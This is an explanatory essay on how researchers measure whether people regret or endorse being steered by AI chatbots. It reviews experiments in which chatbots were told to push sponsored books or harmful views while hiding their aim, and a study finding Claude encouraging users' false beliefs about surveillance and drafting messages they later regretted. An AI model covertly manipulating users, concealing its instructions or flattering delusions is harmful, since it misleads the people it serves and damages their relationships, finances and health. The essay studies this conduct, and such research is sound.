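A simpler approach is to ask people whether they would make the same choice again, as one of the statements in the Decision Regret Scale does. The question is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to use the word "regret", but it doesn't specify what they should imagine knowing the second time. Ana could answer yes because she would pick the risky fund again if she knew only what the chatbot had told her, or no because she now knows about the bad years. Adding "knowing what you know now" removes the ambiguity but makes the outcome more likely to influence her answer.

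Researchers can also ask about future actions. Smith and colleagues asked participants whether they planned to act on at least some of the chatbot's advice, then asked again after revealing its hidden incentive. This question suits advice that people have not yet had a chance to follow. As with any question about intentions, the answer is not binding, so someone may say she will ignore the advice and then follow it.

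### Approval of the influence itself

Ana may judge the fund differently from the chatbot, so a researcher has to ask about the influence directly. Smith and colleagues came close to this. Participants rated how accurate, well-rounded, biased and helpful the advice was, both before and after the reveal. After the reveal, they also said whether they had changed their opinion of the chatbot or its information, and whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong.

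The same person can give different answers to these questions. She might find the advice accurate but the incentive disgraceful. She might also condemn the incentive in general without feeling that the chatbot had wronged her. To find out whether she has a complaint of her own, the researcher could ask Chwang's question, whether she minds what the chatbot did to her.

Approval of an influence also depends on who is behind it. *American attitudes toward nudges* describes research by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, who found that people thought less of a nudge when they opposed its goal or the policymaker using it. The differences between political camps disappeared when the description mentioned neither the goal nor the policymaker. A similar effect could distort how people judge chatbots. Someone who dislikes a company may condemn its chatbot for something they would forgive in a charity's chatbot.

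A researcher could check for this by describing the same tactics to all participants but naming the company to only some of them. Leaving out the goal would be harder, because much of what Ana would be judging is that the chatbot was working for someone else.

### Paying to keep a nudge or to stop it

People may say they approve of a nudge without caring much about it. Economists find out how much they care by asking them to give up money. Allcott and Kessler (2019) did this in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, the study of home energy reports that Sunstein cites. These letters compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. A utility in New York State sent about 10,000 households up to four reports each over one winter. The last report came with a survey that offered each household a series of choices between a cheque alone and a cheque plus another year of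 reports.

*The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments, gives the example of a household that prefers four more reports plus $9 to a cheque for $10. That household must value the reports at $1 or more. By varying the amounts, the researchers could narrow down the value. They also allowed for negative values. A household that preferred $9 without reports to $10 with them would be willing to pay at least $1 to avoid the reports. The choices determined whether a household actually received a cheque, more reports or both.

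On average, households were willing to pay about $2.80 for a second year of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% preferred not to receive the reports even if they were free. A utility that looked only at the average would miss this third of households and conclude that its customers liked the reports.

The method also captures burdens that an outside observer would miss. Households spent money and time on saving energy, put up with colder rooms, and sometimes felt guilty about their energy use. J-PAL values these burdens at about $2.10 per household. After including them, the researchers estimated that the reports produced a net benefit to society of $0.77 per household, and that omitting them would have overstated the benefit almost fourfold.

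In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott and Kessler (2016) explain that they trust these answers because the households had already received the reports for a year and knew what they were buying. But users of a deceptive chatbot would be putting a price on what they wrongly believed was impartial advice, so a researcher would have to debrief them first.

Even then, the price would apply only to future influence, because a utility can stop sending letters but nobody can undo a conversation Ana has already had. She could say how much she would pay to use the same chatbot for her next pension decision, or to have the company delete its secret instruction. Either answer would show what she thinks of the chatbot now, but not how much its influence on her first decision had harmed her.

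Willingness to pay has familiar weaknesses too. Ten dollars means more to a poor household than to a rich one, so the same price can reflect very different strengths of feeling. The answers also depended on presentation, as households were willing to pay $0.69 less for the same reports when the survey reminded them that the reports compared them with their neighbours.

The number of people who cancel can understate how many dislike a service, though it might seem easier to measure. Households received the reports unless they opted out, and Allcott and Kessler describe inertia in this setting as "extremely powerful". A household that never gets round to cancelling may still dislike the letters, and a user who keeps paying for a chatbot has not necessarily endorsed what it does.

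### Offering the choice again

A post-debrief choice, the same decision offered again after the debriefing, applies directly to what the AI influenced.

This kind of measurement predates chatbots. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2017) studied forms in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The researchers randomly set the default answer to either accepting or rejecting life-prolonging treatment, and told some participants about this beforehand and others afterwards. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, everyone then filled in the form again with no default, so they had to actively choose an answer. But the forms were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by changing or repeating their answers.

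Salvi and colleagues gave participants in their e-book experiment a stake by letting them choose between the book and a dollar after the debriefing, with the choice determining what they received. The amount mattered. When the researchers offered two dollars in a pilot, almost everyone took the money. Hardly anyone would have turned down two dollars for a book even without the debriefing, so the debriefing could not have changed many minds.

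To estimate the effect of the steering, the researcher needs to compare steered participants with others who went through the same procedure without it. Let S₁ be the share of steered participants who keep their choice before the debriefing and S₂ the share who keep it afterwards, and let U₁ and U₂ be the same shares among unsteered participants. The basic estimate is:

(S₂ − S₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

Suppose the researcher randomly gives savers either a steering chatbot or a neutral one. Each saver picks one of two funds and can then keep it or swap it, with real money at stake. Among the steered savers, 90% keep their fund before the debriefing and 70% afterwards, a fall of 20 points. Among the unsteered savers, the share falls 8 points, from 90% to 82%. The estimate is −20 − (−8) = −12 points.

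Without the comparison group, the researcher would wrongly attribute the whole 20-point fall to the steering. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, perhaps because they take the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The debriefing also contains facts about the risky fund's bad years, which could worry a saver whether or not she was steered into choosing it. The unsteered savers hear the same facts and answer the same question twice, so their 8-point fall shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

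The researcher should compare everyone he assigned to each chatbot, whichever fund they picked. If he compared only the savers who picked risky funds, the steered group would include people like Ana, who had leaned towards the safe fund, while most of the unsteered group would have wanted a risky fund all along. The groups would then differ in more than whether they were steered.

The groups still differ in one way, because the researcher can truthfully tell only the steered savers that their chatbot had a secret goal. On hearing this, some may give up a fund they would never have chosen without the chatbot's influence, while others may angrily drop a fund they would have chosen anyway. To learn more about each reaction, he could first give everyone the facts about the funds and repeat the offer, then tell the steered savers about the secret goal and offer the choice once more.

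A clean comparison group can be hard to find. Salvi and colleagues could compare people who talked to a chatbot with people who used an ordinary search page, but the search page also put sponsored books at the top.

Even a well-designed comparison can hide a lot of movement, because people who change their minds in opposite directions cancel each other out. Here are two invented groups of 100 steered savers:

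| Before and after the debriefing | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fund both times | 55 | 40 |
| Keep it at first, then give it up | 5 | 20 |
| Give it up at first, then keep it | 0 | 15 |
| Give it up both times | 40 | 25 |

In both groups, 60 savers keep their fund before the debriefing and 55 keep it afterwards, so the net change is −5 points. But in Group A only 5 people change their minds, all of them deciding against the fund after first keeping it. In Group B 35 people change their minds, with 20 deciding against the fund and 15 deciding to keep it after all. A study that reported only the net change would make the two groups look the same.

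A debriefing may make an option more attractive as well as less. In the book experiment, a shopper might have taken the dollar because she suspected the chatbot was selling her something, then switched to the book after learning that it wasn't sponsored. Others may switch for no particular reason. Researchers should therefore publish the number of people who switched in each direction, for both the steered and unsteered groups.

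### Design decisions that change the answer

How much regret a researcher finds can depend on what he tells participants. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes an experiment in which people chose between two shortlisted job candidates and later learned how able the chosen candidate was. Some also learned how able the rejected candidate was. Those who didn't felt more regret, perhaps because they could imagine they had turned down someone brilliant. Ana might likewise feel more regret if the researcher told her how the risky fund had performed but not how the safe one had.

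A debriefing can also reveal too much too soon. In the finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the debriefing disclosed that no investment had taken place. A participant who knows this can still say what she thinks of the chatbot, but it makes little sense to ask whether she wants to keep her money in the fund. Smith and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by giving a partial debriefing first and explaining the purpose of the study only after people had rated the advice again.

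Researchers must also decide how long after a decision to ask about regret. People asked immediately have not yet seen the effects of their decision, while those asked a year later know more, but luck has had time to influence their answers. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on fertility decisions in cancer care, notes that regret may change over time and that some researchers therefore separate immediate from delayed regret.

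The delay may change which kinds of influence look harmful. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 92% of participants expected an investor who lost money on shares he had recently bought to feel more regret than one who lost money on shares he had kept. Other psychologists have found that people regret their actions more in the short term but regret what they failed to do more in the long term. If this holds for advice from AI, people asked early will report more regret about a chatbot that talked them into switching funds, and people asked late will report more about one that talked them out of it. Connolly and Reb warn, however, that later experiments have cast doubt on the idea that people generally regret actions more. In one, people expected a football coach whose team had been losing to feel more regret if he lost again with the same team than if he lost after changing it.

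Whether people can reverse a decision matters most when researchers infer endorsement from behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues told participants that their investment strategy was locked, so nobody could have shown regret by changing it. If changing is possible but takes money and effort, as it would for Ana, a researcher could pay the fee and fill in the forms for her, so that leaving the fund would take as little effort as keeping it.

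Finally, the second offer may not include what the person lost. Salvi and colleagues let people exchange their book for a dollar, but not for the book they would have picked without the chatbot's sales talk. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so a shopper could sensibly keep a sponsored novel and still wish she had picked a different one. Keeping it showed that she valued it at more than a dollar, which is a much weaker endorsement than preferring it to the book she would otherwise have picked.

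Offering the lost alternative is easier if the researcher knows what people wanted beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues recorded how participants divided their money before and after the conversation. A researcher reusing this design could reveal the chatbot's goal and then let participants return to their original division, keep the later one or choose a new one. Some might choose a division between the two, which would suggest that they accepted only part of what the chatbot had told them.

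## What do people choose once they learn how an AI steered them?

When Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues let people fill in their advance medical directives again with nothing preselected, the original preselected answers still influenced what people chose. People may have agreed with the answers the preselection had led them to, or found it easier to repeat a hypothetical answer than to think again.

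A chatbot gives people more to object to than a form does, because it can argue for one option while hiding whose interests it serves. In several experiments from 2026, researchers revealed this kind of steering to participants and then asked them to choose again or to judge the chatbot again.

### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. (They later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out the retail price instead, but everyone had chosen in the expectation of getting a book.) A random fifth of the books that each person saw were sponsored, and the five groups differed in how the shop promoted them:

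- The search group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- The neutral-chat group talked to a chatbot that showed a sponsored book first but described every book in neutral terms.
- The persuasive-chat group talked to a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored books hard and never admit it.
- The labelled-chat group had an equally pushy chatbot, but the researchers warned people beforehand that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
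- The subtle-chat group had a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored books without arousing suspicion.

Everyone in the chat groups talked to one of five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Within each group, the models did not differ significantly in how many people chose sponsored books.

People chose between their book and a dollar twice, before and after the debriefing, which revealed which titles were sponsored. Only the second choice counted towards what they received. Each group had about 400 people.

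| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book before the debriefing | Kept it afterwards | Switched from book to dollar | Switched from dollar to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people | 1 person |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people | 5 people |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people | 3 people |
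| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people | 3 people |

People picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and the search group did so only slightly more often. The persuasive-chat group chose one almost three times as often as the search group. Only 22% of the persuasive-chat group said they had noticed any bias, so most of them first learned of it in the debriefing.

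Fewer people kept their book after the debriefing, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that it would not change anyone's decision. The share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a pushy chatbot, by 3.2 points with neutral chat, and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop could easily be chance.

### Thirty-nine changed choices, four reversals

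About 61 of every 100 people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, compared with about 22 with the search page, so the chatbot led about 39 more people to a sponsored book. After the debriefing, about 5 of every 100 people in the chatbot group gave up their book, compared with about 1 in the search group. Subtracting the search group's change leaves about 4 reversals for the 39 choices the chatbot changed. The groups were small, so the true number of reversals could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7.

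The 4 people who stopped preferring their book to a dollar should be compared with the steered readers who still had a book to give up, not with all 39 who picked a different book. In the persuasive-chat group, about 62 of every 100 people had already taken the dollar. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, only about 15 of the 39 still had their book when they learned about the promotion. Four out of 15 is more than a quarter. Dividing by 39 instead gives about a tenth, which would understate the share of steered readers who changed their minds.

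Even that figure holds only if all four had picked a sponsored book because of the chatbot. Some may have given up an unsponsored book out of annoyance, and others a sponsored book they would have chosen anyway. The published results give the number of switches in each group but don't separate sponsored books from unsponsored ones. The share of steered readers who changed their minds could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to a quarter or more.

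The debriefing also looks more consequential in the raw counts than a fall of 5 points suggests. In the persuasive-chat group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book gave it up after the debriefing, or about one in six. In the search group, 10 of 133 did, or about one in thirteen. Salvi and colleagues are right that the large majority kept their book, but the persuasive-chat result probably shouldn't be called endorsement when one in six people changed their choice after learning how the AI had steered them.

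If the reversals came mainly from people whom the chatbot had steered, there should be more of them where it steered more people. Here are the net changes per 100 people, compared with the search group:

| Group | Extra people who chose a sponsored book | Extra people who gave up their book |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 4 | 2 |
| Subtle chat | 18 | 4 |
| Labelled chat | 33 | 4 |
| Persuasive chat | 39 | 4 |

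The persuasive chatbot changed about twice as many choices as the subtle one, but the number of reversals was the same. The neutral chatbot changed hardly any choices, yet 14 of its users gave up their book and only one switched the other way. The figures in the last column are uncertain by about 3 people either way, so there could still be a real relationship. Even so, some people seem to have given up books that no chatbot had talked them into.

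The comparison group also matters. The persuasive chatbot differed from search both in holding a conversation and in trying to persuade people, so comparing it with neutral chat isolates the effect of the persuasion. In that comparison, the persuasive chatbot still led about 34 more people in 100 to choose a sponsored book, but the extra reversals fell from 4 to 2, and those 2 could be due to chance.

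### Satisfied readers or a weak test?

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. Before the debriefing, people who were offered cash for their book kept it at least as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page. If people had merely given in to a sales pitch, the researchers argue, many would have taken the cash. The two groups were also about equally confident that their book was a good fit, scoring it around 3.8 out of 5, and equally likely to say they would read it within a month.

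This is plausible because the sponsored books were probably good. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. When someone asked for, say, a Second World War novel, the system found five matching titles and sponsored one at random. So the chatbot was usually steering people from one suitable book to another. They may have been like Sunstein's Mary, who is happy with whichever health plan her insurer gives her. But a real sponsor chooses which products to promote, and may pay to promote those that earn the most or sell badly without help. The experiment doesn't show how people would feel about being steered to something worse.

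The dollar offer was also a crude way to detect a change of heart. A reader who valued her book at $6 might value it at only $2 after learning about the promotion, but she would still keep it, and the experiment would record no change. Another reader, who valued his book at $1.05, might give it up over a trivial irritation. Only people whose valuation crossed one dollar switched, so the switches give little idea of how much the debriefing lowered people's opinion of their books in general.

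Readers had no chance to swap books, which probably mattered more here than it would have after an ordinary advertisement. Salvi and colleagues analysed the chatbots' descriptions of the books and found that the best predictors of a sale were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them, rather than praise for the sponsored title. The researchers didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so the tactics may not have caused the sales. From the debriefing, readers learned which books were sponsored, but not what they would have liked about a novel that the chatbot had dismissed in one dull sentence.

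These weaknesses would all hide regret, but the labelled-chat group suggests that the study may also overstate it. The researchers had warned this group about the promotion, and every sponsored book carried a label, so people in it should have learned less from the debriefing than the others did. If people gave up their books because they had just learned about the sponsorship, fewer in this group should have done so. Yet the share who kept their book fell by 5.0 points, almost exactly as much as in the persuasive-chat group.

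Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. Only 40% of the labelled-chat group said they had noticed any bias, which supports this explanation. The debriefing, by contrast, presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. On this account, people in the labelled group learned something important from the debriefing and changed their minds because of it.

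Alternatively, the word "manipulation" may make people want to distance themselves from whatever they have just been given, whether or not anyone steered them to it. That would also explain why people gave up books after talking to the neutral chatbot. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same facts, but telling half of them that publishers had paid to promote some of the books and the other half that an AI had manipulated them. If the second group gave up many more books, the word would explain a good part of the reversals.

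The experiment may therefore have overstated regret through its debriefing and understated it through the alternatives it offered, so the share of people who regretted what the chatbot had done could be higher or lower than the 5-point fall. The fall does show that most people who had preferred their book to a dollar still did after learning about the promotion. We don't know how many would have preferred a different book.

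### When the chatbot's aim was harmful

Talking someone into a sponsored novel is harmless, but Smith and colleagues gave their chatbot a harmful aim, such as persuading someone that overwork leads to better outcomes or that companies generally act in their users' best interests. Participants chose a question from topics they were unsure about and exchanged at least seven messages with the chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They rated its advice before and after the researchers revealed its aim.

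These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral, from the 250 people who had an ordinary chat and the 238 who saw notices about the chatbot's tactics and motives:

| Rating of the advice | No notices, before the reveal | No notices, after | Notices, before the reveal | Notices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
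| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The reveal made people who had seen no notices think considerably worse of the advice. They rated it about a point less accurate and about a point more biased. Their intention to act on it fell less, by 0.6 points, from slightly above neutral to slightly below.

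That can be rational. A chatbot steering someone toward overwork might also suggest a sensible way to plan her week, and she could keep that suggestion and reject the rest. Asked whether she would act on "at least some" of the advice, she would say yes, as would someone who had accepted the whole argument. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to list the chatbot's recommendations and ask about each one, especially those that served its hidden aim.

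The timing of the disclosure may also have mattered. After the reveal, people who had seen no notices still rated their intention to act at 3.63, higher than the 3.23 reported before the reveal by people who had seen notices. But besides disclosing the motive earlier, the notices highlighted particular phrases and explained how each might be influencing the reader, whereas the reveal came all at once after the conversation had ended.

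Smith and colleagues also asked participants how much learning the true aim had changed their opinions. The two groups gave similar answers on average, but people who had seen notices were more likely to write that the reveal had confirmed a suspicion, while the others were more likely to describe it as new information. A similar amount of change could therefore mean that one person had corrected a view and another had become surer of a view they already held.

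Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so their ratings can't be compared with those of people who talked to an honest one. Some of the fall might have come from a researcher telling participants that the advice was manipulative and then asking for their ratings again, whatever the chatbot had said.

More importantly, the researchers never asked about the belief again after the reveal. By the end of the conversation, people without notices had moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's harmful aim, and nobody knows whether the reveal reversed this shift. We can't tell from their ratings of the advice, because someone can call an argument biased and still believe its conclusion.

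Shen and colleagues, whose chatbot was the model for this one, left the same gap in their study of 1,035 advice conversations. Giving the chatbot a harmful hidden incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant's belief would move in the harmful direction. After the conversation, the researchers told participants about the incentive and asked how far they agreed that it was morally wrong. That is a judgement about the motive behind the influence. A participant could condemn a plan to make her dependent on a chatbot and still believe, as the chatbot had argued, that AI can give emotional support.

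The moral question has one use that the ratings of advice lack. Some of the chatbots had hidden incentives that were good for the user, such as supporting her well-being. If people condemned those incentives almost as strongly as the harmful ones, that would suggest they object to secret influence itself, whereas if they condemned only the harmful ones, that would suggest they object to its effects. Either result would help distinguish feeling wronged from judging oneself worse off, but neither would show whether people stood by their new beliefs.

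### Telling people beforehand

Researchers can also reveal the steering in advance and see how much of its effect remains. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, did this with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 government policies and was instructed to keep its persuasive goal secret. The chatbot behaved the same way towards everyone, and only the information on the survey page differed.

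One group saw no disclosure, and their support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points out of 100. A second group saw a prominent label about AI-generated content, and their support rose by 13.1 points. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. But here at least 98% of the people in every group, including the one without a label, realised they were talking to a chatbot, so the label added no new information.

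The remaining group saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. After adjusting for differences between the policies, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the card reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure.

People who saw the card argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Compared with people who saw only the label, they also thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. They were not significantly angrier. They sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, so the chatbot had at least as much opportunity to persuade them.

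About half of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing its instructions. The other half remained among people who had read them, which is closer to an informed endorsement than keeping a book instead of a dollar. But the researchers didn't ask these people whether they were glad to have changed their minds. A person may also know that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still be unable to check its facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also picked policies on which chatbots had been particularly persuasive in an earlier study, so the result applies to persuadable topics.

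The warning in the book experiment had a much less certain effect. With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the warning may well have helped some people. It was also less informative than the card, because the book buyers learned that the chatbot would promote certain titles but not that it had instructions to make the others look worse by comparison. And someone choosing between two appealing novels has less reason to resist than someone whose political views are at stake.

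Smith and colleagues displayed notices that were more specific still, pointing to individual sentences during the conversation. These notices prevented most of the movement towards the chatbot's aim. People seem to resist more when they learn more about how the chatbot is trying to influence them, though the three experiments also differed in their topics, models and what they measured.

The same person could reach different verdicts depending on whether they learned the chatbot's instructions before or after the conversation. If people who learned them afterwards corrected for them completely, their support for the policy should fall by about 7 points, to the level of those who had read the card first. If it fell by only 2, the other 5 points would be influence that they would have resisted if told beforehand but did not undo when told afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not include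 a group that was told afterwards. The experiment on medical directives did inform some people early and others late. A researcher could do the same with a chatbot and ask for everyone's opinion once they all knew its instructions.

Suppose Ana would have refused the risky fund if she had read the chatbot's secret instruction before the conversation, but she keeps the fund when she learns of the instruction afterwards. She would count as endorsing the fund if researchers asked her after the debrief, but people like her would count as protected from it in an experiment that disclosed the instruction in advance. A company that published only the post-debrief choices could truthfully report that most of its customers stood by their decisions, even if many of them would have chosen differently had they known about the instruction beforehand.

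## What does regret show in ordinary conversations with AI?

Outside a study, Ana would probably never find out about the chatbot's secret instruction. Nobody debriefs ordinary users or asks them a week later whether they stand by what they did. To learn how often people regret an AI's influence in daily life, researchers can look for people who mention it unprompted, usually by complaining to the chatbot.

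Sharma and colleagues searched for such complaints in 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. In the worrying conversations they found, users typically asked Claude what to think or do, and Claude told them. Most of these conversations, unlike Ana's, had no hidden sponsor. Claude's answers were steering only in the sense that a chatbot's training may reward it for giving people the answers they like.

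### From possible harm to actual harm

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. A conversation is disempowering if it makes any of these conditions worse. The researchers chose these three conditions because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

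In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They call it reality distortion if an AI convinces her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It is value judgement distortion if the AI pressures her into putting economic needs first although she cares more about wildlife. It is action distortion if she is short of time and submits a public comment, drafted by the AI, that doesn't express her position.

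To apply these definitions, a researcher has to know what the person really values, and a transcript rarely shows that. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness, so he could override her wishes, though many doctors don't. Similarly, a user who has Claude write every message to her husband gives it the power to misrepresent her, even if each message says exactly what she means.

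To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe potential at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. When the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs of "actualized" distortion, Sharma and colleagues' term for harm that had actually happened.

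### What counts as regret

For actions, the main sign of actual harm is regret. Under the instructions to Opus, the user must have taken a specific action because of the AI's guidance or influence, and she must express regret, resentment or a recognition that the action did not reflect her own judgement or values. She must also link the action to the AI in her own words. Opus may not attribute an action to the AI just because the user discussed it with the AI.

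Two invented conversations show how the rule works. After a quarrel with her sister, Priya asks a chatbot to write a reply. It writes a long, cold message about boundaries, which she calls perfect and sends. Two hours later, she returns to the same chat and writes that the message sounded nothing like her, that her sister has blocked her, and that she wishes she had never let the chatbot talk her into it. Her conversation meets both conditions, so it counts.

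Tom asks whether to take a job in another city. The chatbot lists the pros and cons and leans towards accepting. Tom says he has thought it over and will take the job. A month later he writes in the same chat that he hates the job and wishes he hadn't moved, and he asks how to get out of his lease. This conversation doesn't count, because the instructions exclude informed choices like this one even if they turn out badly. Tom regrets the decision but doesn't blame the chatbot for it, and he seems to have weighed its advice and made up his own mind.

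They also exclude regret about technical advice that failed and about anything the user did before the conversation. They exclude regret about cheating too, because a student who submits an AI's essay knows what he is doing. They do include regret about using the AI at all, so someone who says she keeps coming back although she knows she shouldn't would count, even if she has no complaint about the advice.

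Unlike the Decision Regret Scale, the rule ties regret to the AI, but it relies on users to work out what influenced them, and people are less likely to blame their actions on an influence that is harder to notice. Priya could see that the words weren't hers, but Tom would have no way of knowing whether he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had listed the disadvantages last.

### The people who went on believing

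For false beliefs, however, Opus could count a conversation if the user said that the belief had grown stronger or that she had acted on it, whether or not she regretted anything.

| Kind of distortion | Must the user object to it? | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes | 0.018% | 270 |
| Reality | No | 0.048% | 720 |
| Value judgement | Yes | None detected | 0 |

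The rates were much higher in personal conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, about 0.57% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, or roughly 1 in 175, showed signs of actual harm.

Sharma and colleagues published an AI-written summary of about 50 conversations in each of the first two groups. In the first, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many of them regretted it at once. They said that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition, and some reported that the other person had rejected or blocked them. (The phrases are illustrative, because the summaries don't quote users word for word.)

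People in the second group had come to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence services were watching them, or that someone who had died was alive and stalking them. Claude had encouraged these beliefs. Some people acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements, and the summary also mentions financial losses, legal trouble and damaged health. Yet most of them still held their beliefs, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

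These results don't show that people usually regret letting an AI write their messages. Opus counted an action only if the user objected to it, so everyone it counted was unhappy by definition. The study found about 13,000 conversations with at least moderate potential for action distortion, and about 270 of them, or 2%, had signs of actual harm. The other 98% must include people who were pleased with the result, people who never sent the message, and people who sent it and never told Claude what happened, but the study can't show how many of each.

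The finding about false beliefs is more informative, because the rule allowed people to express regret but didn't require it. Most of them had none. People can't regret believing something false while they still think it is true, so the more thoroughly an AI convinces them, the fewer complaints it receives. Suppose one chatbot talks 100 people into sending a message they wouldn't otherwise have sent, and 50 say they regret it. Another convinces 100 people that their families are spying on them, and 5 later realise this was false and say so. A count of regrets would make the second chatbot look ten times safer.

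To count the other 95, someone besides the user has to decide that the belief is false. That is easier to justify than deciding what the user ought to value, since whether Ana's fund has had bad years doesn't depend on her opinion. But a transcript is often poor evidence of the facts. The most common subject of potential reality distortion was what other people think and feel, and some users in the second group had become convinced that someone was secretly in love with them. Opus had only the user's account, so it could identify a belief as unsupported more easily than as false.

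The absence of value judgement distortion is weak evidence that Claude left users' values unchanged. A case counted only if the transcript showed a user adopting a moral view from Claude and then disowning it because of Claude's influence. Someone whose values really had changed would have no reason to disown the new ones, and so would not be counted.

### Why the true figures are probably higher

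Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound on actual harm. People may never realise that they acted against their values, or may realise it only years later, as sometimes happens in relationships. Priya realised within hours, but she counted only because she went back to the same chat. The study looked at each conversation on its own, so it would have missed her if she had phoned a friend or complained to a different chatbot instead. The first round of filtering also lost some cases. In a test on 5,000 user-rated conversations, Haiku removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

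These problems all make the count too low, but mistakes by Opus could also make it too high. The researchers checked its severity ratings against a person's ratings of 50 conversations, and 96% were within one level. They had far fewer examples for checking whether it correctly identified signs of actual harm. They adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them on a handful of real examples, and they found none for value judgements. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many during this process. This is somewhat reassuring, but true cases are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms matters a lot. If Opus wrongly flagged 1 in 100 of the roughly 13,000 conversations with potential for action distortion, those errors would account for about half of the 270.

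Anthropic later let outside researchers use the same analysis tool, and warned that the tool's results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question and that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Some questions that worked well when the outside teams tested them on a public collection of chats gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues could have had a similar problem, since they refined their regret rule on conversations that users had chosen to rate and then applied it to ordinary ones. The 0.018% figure is therefore best read as evidence that volunteered regret exists and is rare.

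### Thumbs up before the consequences

Claude.ai users can also give feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of positive ratings than that.

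Users probably gave many of these ratings before they could know how things would turn out. Priya might have clicked thumbs up when she read the draft and called it perfect, then thumbs down after her sister blocked her. The first click would show that she liked the draft, which matters if a company trains its models on such ratings, but it wouldn't show that she would later stand by sending it.

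Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings were well below average for actions and value judgements but above average for false beliefs. (Opus must therefore have found some value judgement distortion among the rated conversations, although it found none in the December sample.) Anthropic's summary describes the low ratings as a reversal of the earlier pattern, but the study didn't follow the same people from approval to regret. Opus had picked out the action cases largely because the users were complaining, and complaining users can be expected to give low ratings. Sharma and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

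The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to dismiss, since Opus had not selected those conversations for satisfaction. They suggest that people are not always better informed when they judge a conversation after acting on it. Someone who has left her partner because she wrongly believes he is spying on her may be more grateful to the chatbot than she was before she left.

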